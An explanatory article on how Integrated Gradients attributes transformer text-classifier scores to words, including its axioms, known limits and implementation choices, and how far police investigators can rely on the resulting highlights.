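# Integrated Gradients for transformer text classifiers: how it works and whether investigators can rely on it

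## What investigators want from an explained text classifier

Integrated Gradients explains a neural network's output by dividing the score that the network gives to one input, such as a photograph or a message, among the input's parts, so that every pixel or word receives a positive or negative number. For a text classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, the result is usually a passage with some words shaded dark and others shaded lightly or not at all. Researchers have produced such pictures for classifiers that flag escort advertisements for signs of human trafficking, and *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace* (Rodriguez Perez, 2023) called the insights "crucial for law enforcement". Whether an investigator can rely on these insights depends on what the shading measures.

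### Why police use text classifiers

Investigators want a classifier mainly because there are too many advertisements for police to read. Rodriguez Perez cites a figure of about 150,000 new escort advertisements a day and an estimate that 5.5% of advertisements involve sex trafficking. Searching for telltale words works badly because traffickers replace explicit terms with acronyms, emojis and deliberate typing errors. In *Sex Trafficking Detection with Ordinal Regression Neural Networks* (2019), Wang, Laber and colleagues therefore used advertisements graded by experts to train a network that picks out those with a likely link to trafficking, so that an analyst can start with them.

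Another job is to work out which advertisements come from the same people. Investigators usually do this by matching phone numbers and email addresses, but Saxena, Van Dijck and colleagues (2023), in *IDTraffickers*, found such details in only 37% of the 513,705 advertisements they collected. They trained a classifier to recognise the vendor from the text alone, including habits of spelling and punctuation. Saxena (2026), in *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, applies the same idea to vendors on darknet markets, which sell mostly illegal goods over anonymising networks.

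Much of the remaining work is sorting. The FBI often receives about 4,000 phone and email tips in a day, and once received more than 7,000, The Washington Times (2024) reported. An algorithm scores the tips and human reviewers see the highest-priority ones first, according to a US Department of Justice inventory of AI systems. The average case at Britain's Serious Fraud Office has around 5 million documents, according to City AM's *SFO cases tower the Shard*. The texts can also be very short. In *Improving police recorded crime data for domestic violence and abuse* (2025), British researchers used officers' notes, 46 words long on average, to work out whether the suspect was the victim's ex-partner, current partner or relative, which police records often don't specify.

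Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, interviewed twelve criminal investigators at a UK agency about what they would need from an AI tool. One described the incoming data as "enormous", and another complained that existing tools produce many false positives. The investigators cared about speed, but one would accept a slower tool for better accuracy. They also wanted justifications for the tool's output, and one preferred that it flag uncertain results.

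### From text to score

Most recent classifiers of this kind are transformers, neural networks that process all the words of a passage in relation to one another. The British researchers used a small one called DistilBERT, and their task illustrates the steps.

The software first splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as "partner" usually stays whole, while a rare or misspelled word breaks into pieces. The model then represents each token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers (768 in DistilBERT).

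The embeddings pass through a stack of attention layers. Each layer recalculates every token's list by mixing in information from the other tokens, weighted by how the tokens relate. After a few layers, "partner" has a different list in "her former partner" than in "the partner she lives with". A final layer turns the result into one raw score per class, called a logit.

A formula called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

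$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classifier gives a note logits of 2.0 for ex-partner, 0.5 for current partner and −1.0 for family. These convert to probabilities of about 79%, 17% and 4%, so it labels the note "ex-partner". The 79% is a rescaled score, and investigators can read it as the chance that the label is right only if somebody has checked that about 79% of notes with similar scores are labelled correctly.

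Explaining the score also requires the gradient. Suppose that raising one number in the embedding of "partner" from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the ex-partner logit from 2.00 to 2.03. The logit rose three times as much as the input, so the slope at that point is about 3. The gradient is the set of these slopes for every number in every token's embedding, and a computer can calculate them all in a single backward pass through the network. Developers use gradients during training to adjust the network's weights. To explain a score, the analyst keeps the weights fixed and measures how the score responds to changes in the input.

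An analyst needs access to the inside of the model to compute gradients, so a commercial system that returns only answers is not enough. A gradient also describes only the effect of a tiny change in the input, whereas an investigator wants to know what a whole word contributed. Integrated Gradients addresses this by adding up gradients along a series of inputs that runs from a neutral reference to the actual text.

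### What the shading means

An attribution is the signed amount of a score that a method assigns to one part of the input. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) defines the task formally. Given a text with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ and a score $f(t)$ for the predicted class, the method must return an importance score $\phi(t_i)$ for each token $t_i$.

The advertisement below and its attributions for the class "high trafficking risk" are invented. Each word counts as one token. Green words raise the score, and red words lower it.

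| new | in | town | here | till | sunday | ask | for | mia | cash | only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| green | pale green | deep green | none | pale green | green | pale red | none | pale red | deep green | green |

The scores add up to 2.4, which in this example is the gap between the advertisement's logit, 2.1, and the neutral reference's logit, −0.3. They don't show how a word's effect depends on its neighbours. "Only" has its own score, but its effect may come entirely from standing next to "cash". Zafar and colleagues object that word-by-word highlighting in general reduces the text to a bag of separate words, although the network used their context.

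An analyst who sees "cash" in deep green might draw any of these conclusions:

- The classifier used the word "cash" in reaching its score.
- The classifier was right to call the advertisement high-risk.
- The word "cash" is evidence of a crime.

An attribution can be direct evidence only about whether the classifier used the word. The calculation uses the trained network, the text and the neutral reference, but not the true answer. If a trafficker and an independent escort post identically worded advertisements, both advertisements get the same shading.

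Finding out whether the classifier was right requires comparing its answers with cases whose facts are known. This check is important because trafficking is rare. If 5.5% of advertisements involve trafficking, 1,000 advertisements include 55 real cases. A classifier that catches 90% of trafficking advertisements and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag about 50 of those cases, along with about 95 of the remaining 945 advertisements. Roughly two in three flags would be false, and each false flag would still come with highlighted words. *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues, 2025), by staff of Europol's Innovation Lab, gives an example from image recognition. A classifier mistook a banana for a handgun, and the explanation highlighted the finger that seemed to be pulling a trigger. The explanation gave a useful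 clue to how the error arose, but the classification was still wrong.

Whether "cash" is evidence of a crime depends on how often traffickers use the word and how often everyone else does. Suppose it appears in 60% of trafficking advertisements and 50% of the rest. Finding it then raises the probability of trafficking from 5.5% to about 6.5%, which gives investigators little reason to act. The word could still get a large attribution, for instance because the people who labelled the training data considered cash payment suspicious. Rodriguez Perez generated training labels largely from rules of thumb, and a classifier trained on such labels learns to reproduce the rules.

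Several of the wishes that Nowack and colleagues recorded therefore call for something other than an attribution. A confidence score or a warning of uncertainty concerns whether the answer is correct. *Improving police recorded crime data for domestic violence and abuse* describes a way to meet that need without highlighting any words, which is to withhold DistilBERT's answer when its top probability falls below a threshold. When this left answers for about 60% of the notes, the share of "current partner" answers that were correct rose from 73% to 91%. Officers could review the remaining notes by hand.

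### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be wrong even about whether the classifier used a word. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

How sensible an explanation looks to an investigator can differ from how accurately it describes the model. Suppose that most of the high-risk advertisements in the training data happened to come from weekends, and that the classifier relies heavily on "sunday" as a result. An explanation that highlights "cash only" but not "sunday" would satisfy an experienced detective but misdescribe the model. One that highlights "sunday" would look silly but expose a serious defect. However, a silly-looking explanation doesn't prove that the model is defective, because, as Zocholl and colleagues point out, meaningless highlights can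 come from the model, the explanation method or both.

They also state that no known explanation method is guaranteed to fully reflect how a model works. They ran four methods on the same model and the same photograph of a hand holding a gun, and got four clearly different heatmaps. A reader who saw only one heatmap would not have known that the methods disagreed. They also worry that people tend to accept an explanation that looks impressive or matches what they already believed, and then stop questioning the output.

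User approval is a poor check on whether an explanation is faithful to the model. *Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement* (Herrewijnen, Loerakker et al., 2024) found that Dutch police employees who work with a text classifier valued usability and usefulness more than interpretability and understandability. That preference is sensible for people with work to do, but an officer can judge whether a highlight helps with a task without being able to tell whether it matches the network's arithmetic.

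### How much each use demands

Finding faults in a model requires the least from an explanation. A developer who notices heavy shading on "sunday" needs it to show only that the classifier used the word, and can test this by deleting the word, scoring the text again and inspecting the training data. If the attribution was misleading, the developer loses only some time. Accuracy figures can hide some of these faults. Zocholl and colleagues give the example of a deepfake detector that separates real images from fake ones by file size and format, because these differed between the two groups in its training data.

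Choosing leads demands more, because the analyst acts on the output without inspecting the model. The analyst relies mainly on the classifier's score, and so needs to know how often high scores are wrong. Shading can help the analyst decide faster whether to open or drop a lead, but it can also speed up a mistake, and persuasive highlights will keep a false lead open longer than it should be. Saxena describes the linking of vendor accounts as a "starting point for investigations", which is about how much weight it should carry. A lead takes up some hours of an agency's time, provided that somebody actually checks it.

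An error that leads to a search or an arrest harms a person outside the agency. Saxena names wrongful accusation among the dangers. The officer has to give reasons for suspecting this person of this offence, and "the classifier relied on the word 'cash'" describes only the software. The classifier's output could contribute to those reasons if tests on similar advertisements had established its error rate, but most of the support would have to come from facts outside the model, such as a payment record or a witness. Zocholl and colleagues observe that explanations are most valuable to people whom a system has wrongly flagged. An unfaithful explanation would lead such a person to contest the wrong point.

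The requirements are strictest when a classifier's output is used as proof at trial. The prosecution has to establish what the defendant did, and the defence can attack every step between the shaded word and that conclusion: the labels in the training data, the error rate, and the choice of explanation method and its settings. Courts apply their own standards to such evidence, and some of the researchers who build these classifiers advise against offering it. Saxena and colleagues, for example, urge police to treat their findings as aids to investigation, "not as direct evidence".

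## How Integrated Gradients divides a score among the inputs

A gradient can be zero even when the input made all the difference to the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients partly to fix this. They illustrate the problem with a network that has a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

Consider the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. ReLU, a common component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The function's output therefore rises steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. Suppose the baseline (the neutral reference) is 0 and the actual input is 2. The output rose from 0 to 1 and only $x$ changed, so $x$ should get credit for the whole rise. But the gradient at 2 is 0 because the curve is flat there, so a method that uses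 only that gradient gives $x$ no credit.

A text classifier's output can flatten out in the same way. Suppose an advertisement contains three suspicious phrases, and any one of them alone would push the predicted probability close to 1. Slightly weakening any one phrase barely changes the probability, so all three phrases get gradients near zero.

Integrated Gradients averages the slope over the whole path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives $x$ an attribution of 1.

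### The formula

For a score $F$, an input $x$ made up of $n$ numbers and a baseline $x'$, the attribution of the $i$-th number is:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

- $x_i - x'_i$ is the distance between the number's baseline value and its actual value. A number that is the same in both gets an attribution of zero, however steep the slope.
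- $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is an intermediate input on the straight line between the two. It equals the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the actual input at $\alpha = 1$, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ every number is halfway.
- $\partial F / \partial x_i$ is the slope of the score with respect to the $i$-th number at that intermediate input.
- The integral averages these slopes over the line.

An input's attribution is therefore its distance from the baseline times the average slope. In a transformer the inputs are the numbers in the embeddings, so DistilBERT has 768 attributions for each token. The analyst usually adds these up into one figure per token. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues set every number in the baseline to zero, which is one of several options.

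### Why the attributions add up

Write $\gamma(\alpha)$ for the intermediate input at $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ increases slightly, every number moves a little toward its actual value, and the chain rule of calculus gives the resulting change in the score:

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\gamma(\alpha)) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes the total change in the score, $F(x) - F(x')$. On the right, each term becomes one attribution:

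$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property, called completeness, is why the attributions in the invented advertisement about Mia add up to the difference between its logit and the baseline's. Analysts can also use it to check their calculations, since a computer only approximates the integral, and with a poor approximation the attributions don't add up to that difference.

The derivation requires the score to have a gradient along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that the score is continuous and has a gradient at almost every possible input. Lerma and Lucas (2021) pointed out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this assumption is too weak, because the whole line could lie along a crease, where the score has no gradient. For example, the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has a crease wherever $x_1 = x_2$, which includes the whole line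 from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients is undefined for that line, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Lerma and Lucas proved completeness for functions of limited steepness that have a gradient at almost every point of the line. The problem is unlikely to affect an analyst who uses DistilBERT, which has a smooth function in place of ReLU.

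### The other axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a way to judge attribution methods without relying on experiments. When an explanation looked wrong, no test that they could think of told them whether to blame the method, the model or the altered inputs used in the test. They therefore wrote down axioms, meaning properties that a good method should have, and looked for a method that had them. Besides completeness, the main ones are:

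- Sensitivity: if the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the score differs too, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. In the ReLU example, Integrated Gradients gives 1 and the plain gradient gives 0.
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the score gets zero. If a classifier ignores everything after the 512th token, the 600th token gets nothing.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that always produce the same output get the same attributions. It makes no difference whether a network computes $2(x_1 + x_2)$ or $2x_1 + 2x_2$.
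- Linearity: attributions combine in the same way as scores. If "cash" gets 0.6 from one classifier and 0.2 from another, it gets 0.4 from a classifier that averages their scores.
- Symmetry: features with interchangeable roles and equal values get equal attributions. If a classifier ignores word order and "cash" appears twice, both occurrences get the same figure.

Integrated Gradients has all these properties because it depends only on slopes along a straight line. For example, identical functions have identical slopes, and a feature that never affects the score has a slope of zero everywhere.

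Implementation invariance is harder to satisfy than it looks. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation are two methods that pass the score backward through the network, layer by layer, under their own rules for dividing it. Sundararajan and colleagues tried them on two networks that always give the same output:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

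At the input $(3, 1)$ both networks output 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1.5 and $x_2$ an attribution of −0.5 in both networks. The other two methods each give different attributions for the two networks. This would be awkward for an investigator, because classifiers from two training runs could behave identically and still get different explanations.

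### Cost sharing and Shapley values

Economists had already worked on the same division problem. Suppose several towns must split the bill for a shared water system that costs $F(x)$, where $x_i$ is the demand of town $i$. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1974. Their method raises all demands from zero in proportion and charges each town for the cost that its own growing demand adds along the way. Integrated Gradients is the same calculation, with features in place of towns and the baseline in place of zero demand.

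The demands could also grow in another order, such as one town's full demand and then the next town's. Each path from the baseline to the input divides the total in its own way, and a method that divides the score along such a path is called a path method. In 2004 the economist Eric Friedman proved that path methods and averages of them are the only cost-sharing methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy. His theorem covers monotone paths, on which no demand decreases.

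The choice of route can change the answer completely. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. The output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight line the intermediate inputs are $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, so $x_1$ is always the smaller number. The slope is therefore 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, and Integrated Gradients gives:

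$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 1 \times 1 = 1, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3 \times 0 = 0$$

The Shapley-Shubik method switches the features from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over every possible order. The minimum stays at 0 until both $x_1$ and $x_2$ have been switched, so the feature switched second gets the full 1. Each feature is second in one of the two orders, so each gets ½ on average.

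Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". Integrated Gradients identifies the bottleneck, which is a reasonable goal. But an analyst would be wrong to read the zero attribution for $x_2$ as "the model didn't need this", because setting $x_2$ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Shapley-Shubik belongs to a family of methods called Shapley values, best known in machine learning through a tool named SHAP. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes how Shapley-Shubik relates to Integrated Gradients. With two features, the possible inputs form a rectangle. Integrated Gradients follows its diagonal, while Shapley-Shubik averages the routes along its edges. If the analyst cuts each feature into many small steps and treats every step as a separate feature, most of the Shapley routes lie close to the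 diagonal, and the two methods converge on the same answer for smooth functions.

Otherwise the two methods usually give different results, though the difference is often smaller than in the minimum example. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the total is 216. Integrated Gradients gives 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, while the Shapley calculation gives them 170 and 46.

A more practical difference is how much computation each method needs. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) explains that the computation for exact Shapley values grows exponentially with the number of features. The calculation needs a score for every combination of present and absent features, or about 70 trillion scores for a police note of 46 words. Analysts therefore have to estimate Shapley values from a sample. Sundararajan and colleagues report that Integrated Gradients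 usually needs between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

### Is Integrated Gradients the only method that satisfies the axioms?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Other researchers later found counterexamples to both claims.

The claim about path methods relied on Friedman's theorem, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share. These assumptions don't fit classifiers, because a word can lower a score. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) uses this difference to build a counterexample, a path on which a feature moves back and forth before reaching its final value. The resulting method satisfies all four axioms, but it can give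 a feature a negative attribution even when no increase in any feature lowers the score, which no average of monotone paths can do.

To rule out such methods, they added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no attribution can be negative if moving the features toward their actual values never lowers the score. Only monotone path methods and their averages remain, and these still include Shapley-Shubik.

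The claim about symmetry fails for a simpler reason. The axiom applies to two features only if they have the same baseline value and the same actual value. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight in those cases and bends in others, so it never violates the axiom. They call this counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line.

Sundararajan and Najmi had meanwhile proposed a different set of axioms that would single out Integrated Gradients, but their proof borrowed from cost sharing in a similar way, and Lundstrom and colleagues disputed it on the same grounds. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then gave four repaired versions:

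| Methods under comparison | Axioms that leave only Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods that use a single monotone path | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality |
| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods that use a baseline, for very smooth (analytic) functions | A fixed rule for dividing products of powers, and continuity |

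Affine scale invariance means that changing units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, doesn't change the attributions. It closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found, because the path must then have the same shape for every input. If the path must be straight when all features change by the same amount, it must also be straight in every other case.

Proportionality requires that when the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each feature gets a share in proportion to its size. Integrated Gradients satisfies this in the example of $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, where 180 and 36 are in the ratio 5 to 1, but the Shapley calculation does not. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the score is at least as steep in one feature as in another at every point, the first gets at least as much attribution per unit of distance. For networks with ReLUs, this version also needs non-decreasing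 positivity or a broader definition of steepness.

The rule for products credits each feature in proportion to how often it appears as a factor. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ at $(2, 2)$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of the total to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally. Continuity then extends the rule to other functions, because if polynomials approximate a function more and more closely, their attributions must approach the function's attributions.

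These results are more persuasive when the extra axioms suit the problem. The numbers in an embedding have no natural units, so affine scale invariance is easy to accept for text. Proportionality makes sense for investors who put money into the same fund, but the sum of the numbers in an embedding means very little. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more sensible in cost sharing, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists.

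Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, treat dividing the score and choosing the path as separate questions. For a given path, their axioms and a technical condition allow only one way to divide the score, which is to add up slopes along the path as Integrated Gradients does. The baseline and the path are still open choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions, and that researchers should report those assumptions with the result.

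*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) still repeats the original theorem, while noting that other paths can preserve symmetry for a particular function. An expert who tells a court that Integrated Gradients is "the only method that satisfies the axioms" should be able to name those axioms.

### What the axioms leave open

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that their axioms rule out artifacts of the attribution method, so a strange result must come from the data or the network. This claim is too strong if an artifact includes a number that misleads people about how the model behaves.

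A score that depends on one feature might rise from 0 to 2 as the feature goes from 0 to 2, then fall to 1 as the feature goes to 3. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, completeness requires an attribution of +1. A larger value would lower the score, but an analyst might conclude the opposite from the positive attribution. The plain gradient, which failed in the ReLU example, is negative here and so gives the right direction.

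Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem affects any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, for any class of models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks. Whatever attribution a feature receives, the class contains models that share that attribution but react in opposite ways to a small change in the feature. Without further assumptions about the model, an investigator using the attribution therefore isn't guaranteed to do better than random guessing about whether raising the feature raises the score, or whether the score reacts at all.

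The researchers also ran experiments, because a theorem about every possible model might not matter much for the models people train. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images, then varied individual features to see how the outputs changed. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did little better than chance at predicting the direction of the change or at identifying features that made no difference. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method beat chance by much on images.

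None of these datasets was text, and the changes were small, whereas an investigator typically wants to know what would happen if a whole word were removed. The difficulty remains with larger changes. In the example of the minimum, returning $x_2$ to its baseline eliminates the score, yet the attribution of $x_2$ is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on many altered inputs.

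Sundararajan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic that the network uses. Suppose that $x_1$ is 1 if "cash" appears in an advertisement and 0 otherwise, and that $x_2$ does the same for "only". One classifier computes $x_1 x_2$, so it reacts only when both words are present. Another computes $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, so each word counts separately. For an advertisement with both words and a baseline with neither, both classifiers score 1, and Integrated Gradients gives each word ½ in both cases. Yet deleting "cash" lowers the first classifier's score to 0 and the second's to ½. An analyst therefore can't distinguish the two classifiers from these attributions, but can do so by deleting each word in turn and scoring the text again.

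## Running the method on a transformer

Integrated Gradients leaves several choices to the analyst, and most of them change how the words are shaded. To explain why a classifier labelled a police note "ex-partner", the analyst must first choose which number to divide among the words.

### Choosing the score

Suppose a very simple classifier gave the invented note its logits of 2.0 for ex-partner, 0.5 for current partner and −1.0 for family. At the baseline, its logits are −0.5, −0.5 and −1.0. The word "former" adds 1.5 to the ex-partner logit, and "partner" adds 1.0 to both the ex-partner and the current-partner logits. The attributions then depend on the score that the analyst chooses:

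| Score explained | "former" | "partner" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-partner logit | +1.5 | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| Ex-partner probability | +0.34 | +0.06 | +0.40 |
| Current-partner logit | 0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Ex-partner logit minus current-partner logit | +1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |

"Partner" gets 40% of the total for the ex-partner logit but only about 16% for the ex-partner probability. The probability depends on all three logits, and "partner" raises the ex-partner and current-partner logits together, so it favors ex-partner only over family. An officer who asks why the classifier chose "ex-partner" over "current partner" needs the last row. Integrated Gradients is linear, so the analyst can calculate that row by subtracting the current-partner logit's attributions from the ex-partner logit's.

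Probabilities also flatten out near 100%. With two classes, a text with a logit lead of 5 gets a probability of 99.3% and a text with a lead of 10 gets 99.995%, so the attributions add up to nearly the same total for both. Xplique's software documentation page *Integrated Gradients* recommends explaining the logit. The worked example in Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models* uses the probability. Either can be reasonable, but a reader needs to know which one the analyst used.

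The attributions also depend on which class is being explained. The Python package transformers-interpret uses the predicted class unless the user names another, according to PyPI's *transformers interpret*. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so the attributions for one class's probability are the negatives of those for the other's. This isn't generally true of attributions for logits.

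A reader who assumes the wrong class will read the colours backwards. Belew (2025), in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, studied classifiers that look for sentences in which a court overrules earlier law. One classifier was 99% confident, wrongly, that a sentence did this. Belew's attributions for that sentence add up to −2.75 because they explain the score for the correct class. The red words in Belew's display therefore pushed the classifier toward its mistake.

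### Choosing the layer

A transformer receives text as a sequence of numbers, each giving a token's position in a vocabulary list. Tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may have nothing in common, and no number between them represents a blend of the two, so there is no slope to measure. *Multimodal VQA Interpret*, a tutorial for the open-source library Captum, explains that the analyst must therefore attribute the score to the embeddings.

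The calculation would also work at deeper layers, because their values are continuous too. But after an attention layer, the list of numbers for "partner" already contains information from "former", so the attribution for "partner" would include part of the effect of "former". Seldon therefore uses the embedding layer.

In BERT, the larger model from which researchers derived DistilBERT, a token's embedding is the sum of three lists: one for the word, one for its position in the text, and one for its segment, which marks whether the token belongs to the first or second of two texts. DistilBERT has no segment list. An analyst who varies only the word list learns what the words contributed, given their positions. Setting the whole sum to zero also removes the positions, so each token's attribution mixes the effect of the word with the effect of its position.

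If the baseline keeps every token's position and segment, their embeddings cancel out in $x - x'$, and both approaches give the same answer. However, BERT rescales the sum before passing it on, so an analyst who computes attributions after the rescaling follows a somewhat different path and gets somewhat different results.

By default, transformers-interpret uses word embeddings alone. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of transformers-interpret*, a copy of the package's release notes, includes an example with the review "This was a really good film I enjoyed it a lot". With word embeddings, "lot" gets the highest attribution, 0.62, and "was" gets 0.14, but with position embeddings "was" gets 0.97 and "lot" gets 0.04.

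These exact figures may be unreliable. The example uses RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that numbers token positions differently, and the package's developer later found that the software had been giving such models the wrong position numbers. The package was therefore explaining scores that differed from the classifier's real ones. Investigators can check for this problem by comparing the score inside the explanation software with the score the classifier gives when it runs normally.

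### Markers, long texts and split words

BERT adds a marker named CLS to the start of every text and one named SEP to the end. Seldon keeps these markers unchanged in the baseline, so the input and baseline don't differ there and the markers get zero attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues did the same with the start and end markers in a translation system. BERT classifiers usually compute their answer from the CLS position, so zero attribution doesn't mean that the marker has no effect on the output.

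If the baseline replaces the markers along with the words, the markers get a share of the score. This happens in a notebook for TextAttack, a library for testing text classifiers with altered inputs. Software can give markers a share in other ways too. In a question-answering example from PyPI, one separator gets −0.10, which is larger in magnitude than most words' attributions. An analyst who leaves the markers out of the visualization should report their share, because otherwise the attributions shown don't add up to the total.

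Long texts raise a different problem, because BERT accepts at most 512 tokens and developers often set a lower limit, such as the 256 tokens in Seldon's example. The software discards the rest of the text before classification. *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used 16,000 US diplomatic cables, in which the median sensitive cable had 276 words and the median non-sensitive one had 64. A limit of 256 tokens therefore cuts off the end of more than half of the sensitive cables, even though the researchers noticed that sensitive material often clusters at the beginning and end. The shading should show where the text was cut off, because a discarded paragraph would otherwise look like one that the classifier processed but that didn't affect the result.

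One word can consist of several tokens. An analyst can add up the attributions of the pieces, which preserves completeness. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) does this with a RoBERTa model whose tokenizer splits "unmotivated" into three pieces. transformers-interpret returns the pieces separately. In one of its examples, for the label "technology", "Macbook" is split into "Mac", which gets 0.25, and "book", which gets −0.06. Adding them gives the word 0.19, while averaging them gives about 0.09.

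Averaging would be especially misleading for escort advertisements, because deliberate misspellings tend to break into many pieces and each extra piece would dilute the word's score. Adding can mislead too. If one piece gets +0.5 and the next −0.5, the word appears unshaded, so the analyst should keep each piece's score.

### Approximating the integral

A computer can't measure the slope at every point on the path, so it averages the slopes at $m$ points. Sundararajan and colleagues used the right-endpoint rule, which divides the path into $m$ equal steps and takes the slope at the far end of each:

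$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

The earlier example of $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where the exact attribution is 1, shows how large the error can be. Four steps from the baseline of 0 to the input of 2 put the points at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, counting the corner at $x = 1$ as flat, as software normally does. The average slope is therefore ¼, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 0.5. More steps bring the result closer to 1:

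| Steps | Computed attribution | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 300 | about 0.993 | about −0.007 |

Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5% of the exact total. Twenty steps are too few here because they leave an error of 10%. Sundararajan's team used 100 to 1,000 steps for its translation system because the network was highly nonlinear.

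Accuracy depends on the position of the points as well as their number. Taking the slope at the middle of each of the four steps gives exactly 1, but only because the corner is halfway along the path. Many programs use Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which spaces its points unevenly and gives them different weights. With $m$ points, it is exact whenever the slope along the path is a polynomial of degree $2m - 1$ or less. It therefore works well for smooth functions, but its advantage shrinks when the function has corners.

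Aghababaei and colleagues tried between 50 and 1,000 steps on their RoBERTa model, which scores how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals. The numerical error improved little beyond about 300 steps, so they used 300. They also tested the explanations by deleting the highest-ranked words and rescoring the text. The results were almost the same for every number of steps they tried, so this kind of test can miss numerical errors that leave the word ranking mostly intact.

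Many analysts will accept the default settings. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* reference page gives the library's defaults as 50 points and Gauss-Legendre quadrature, and Seldon's *integrated gradients* page lists the same defaults for its own software. The transformers-interpret package relies on Captum and also uses 50 points. Its latest version dates from April 2023, according to piwheels' *transformers-interpret*, but pepy.tech's *transformers-interpret* still lists about 4,500 downloads in a month. The TextAttack notebook uses 10 points, as will anyone who copies its code unchanged.

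Captum also uses a baseline of zero if the analyst provides none. When the input consists of token numbers, zero is the padding token in BERT but the start marker in RoBERTa, so the same default can mean different baselines for different models.

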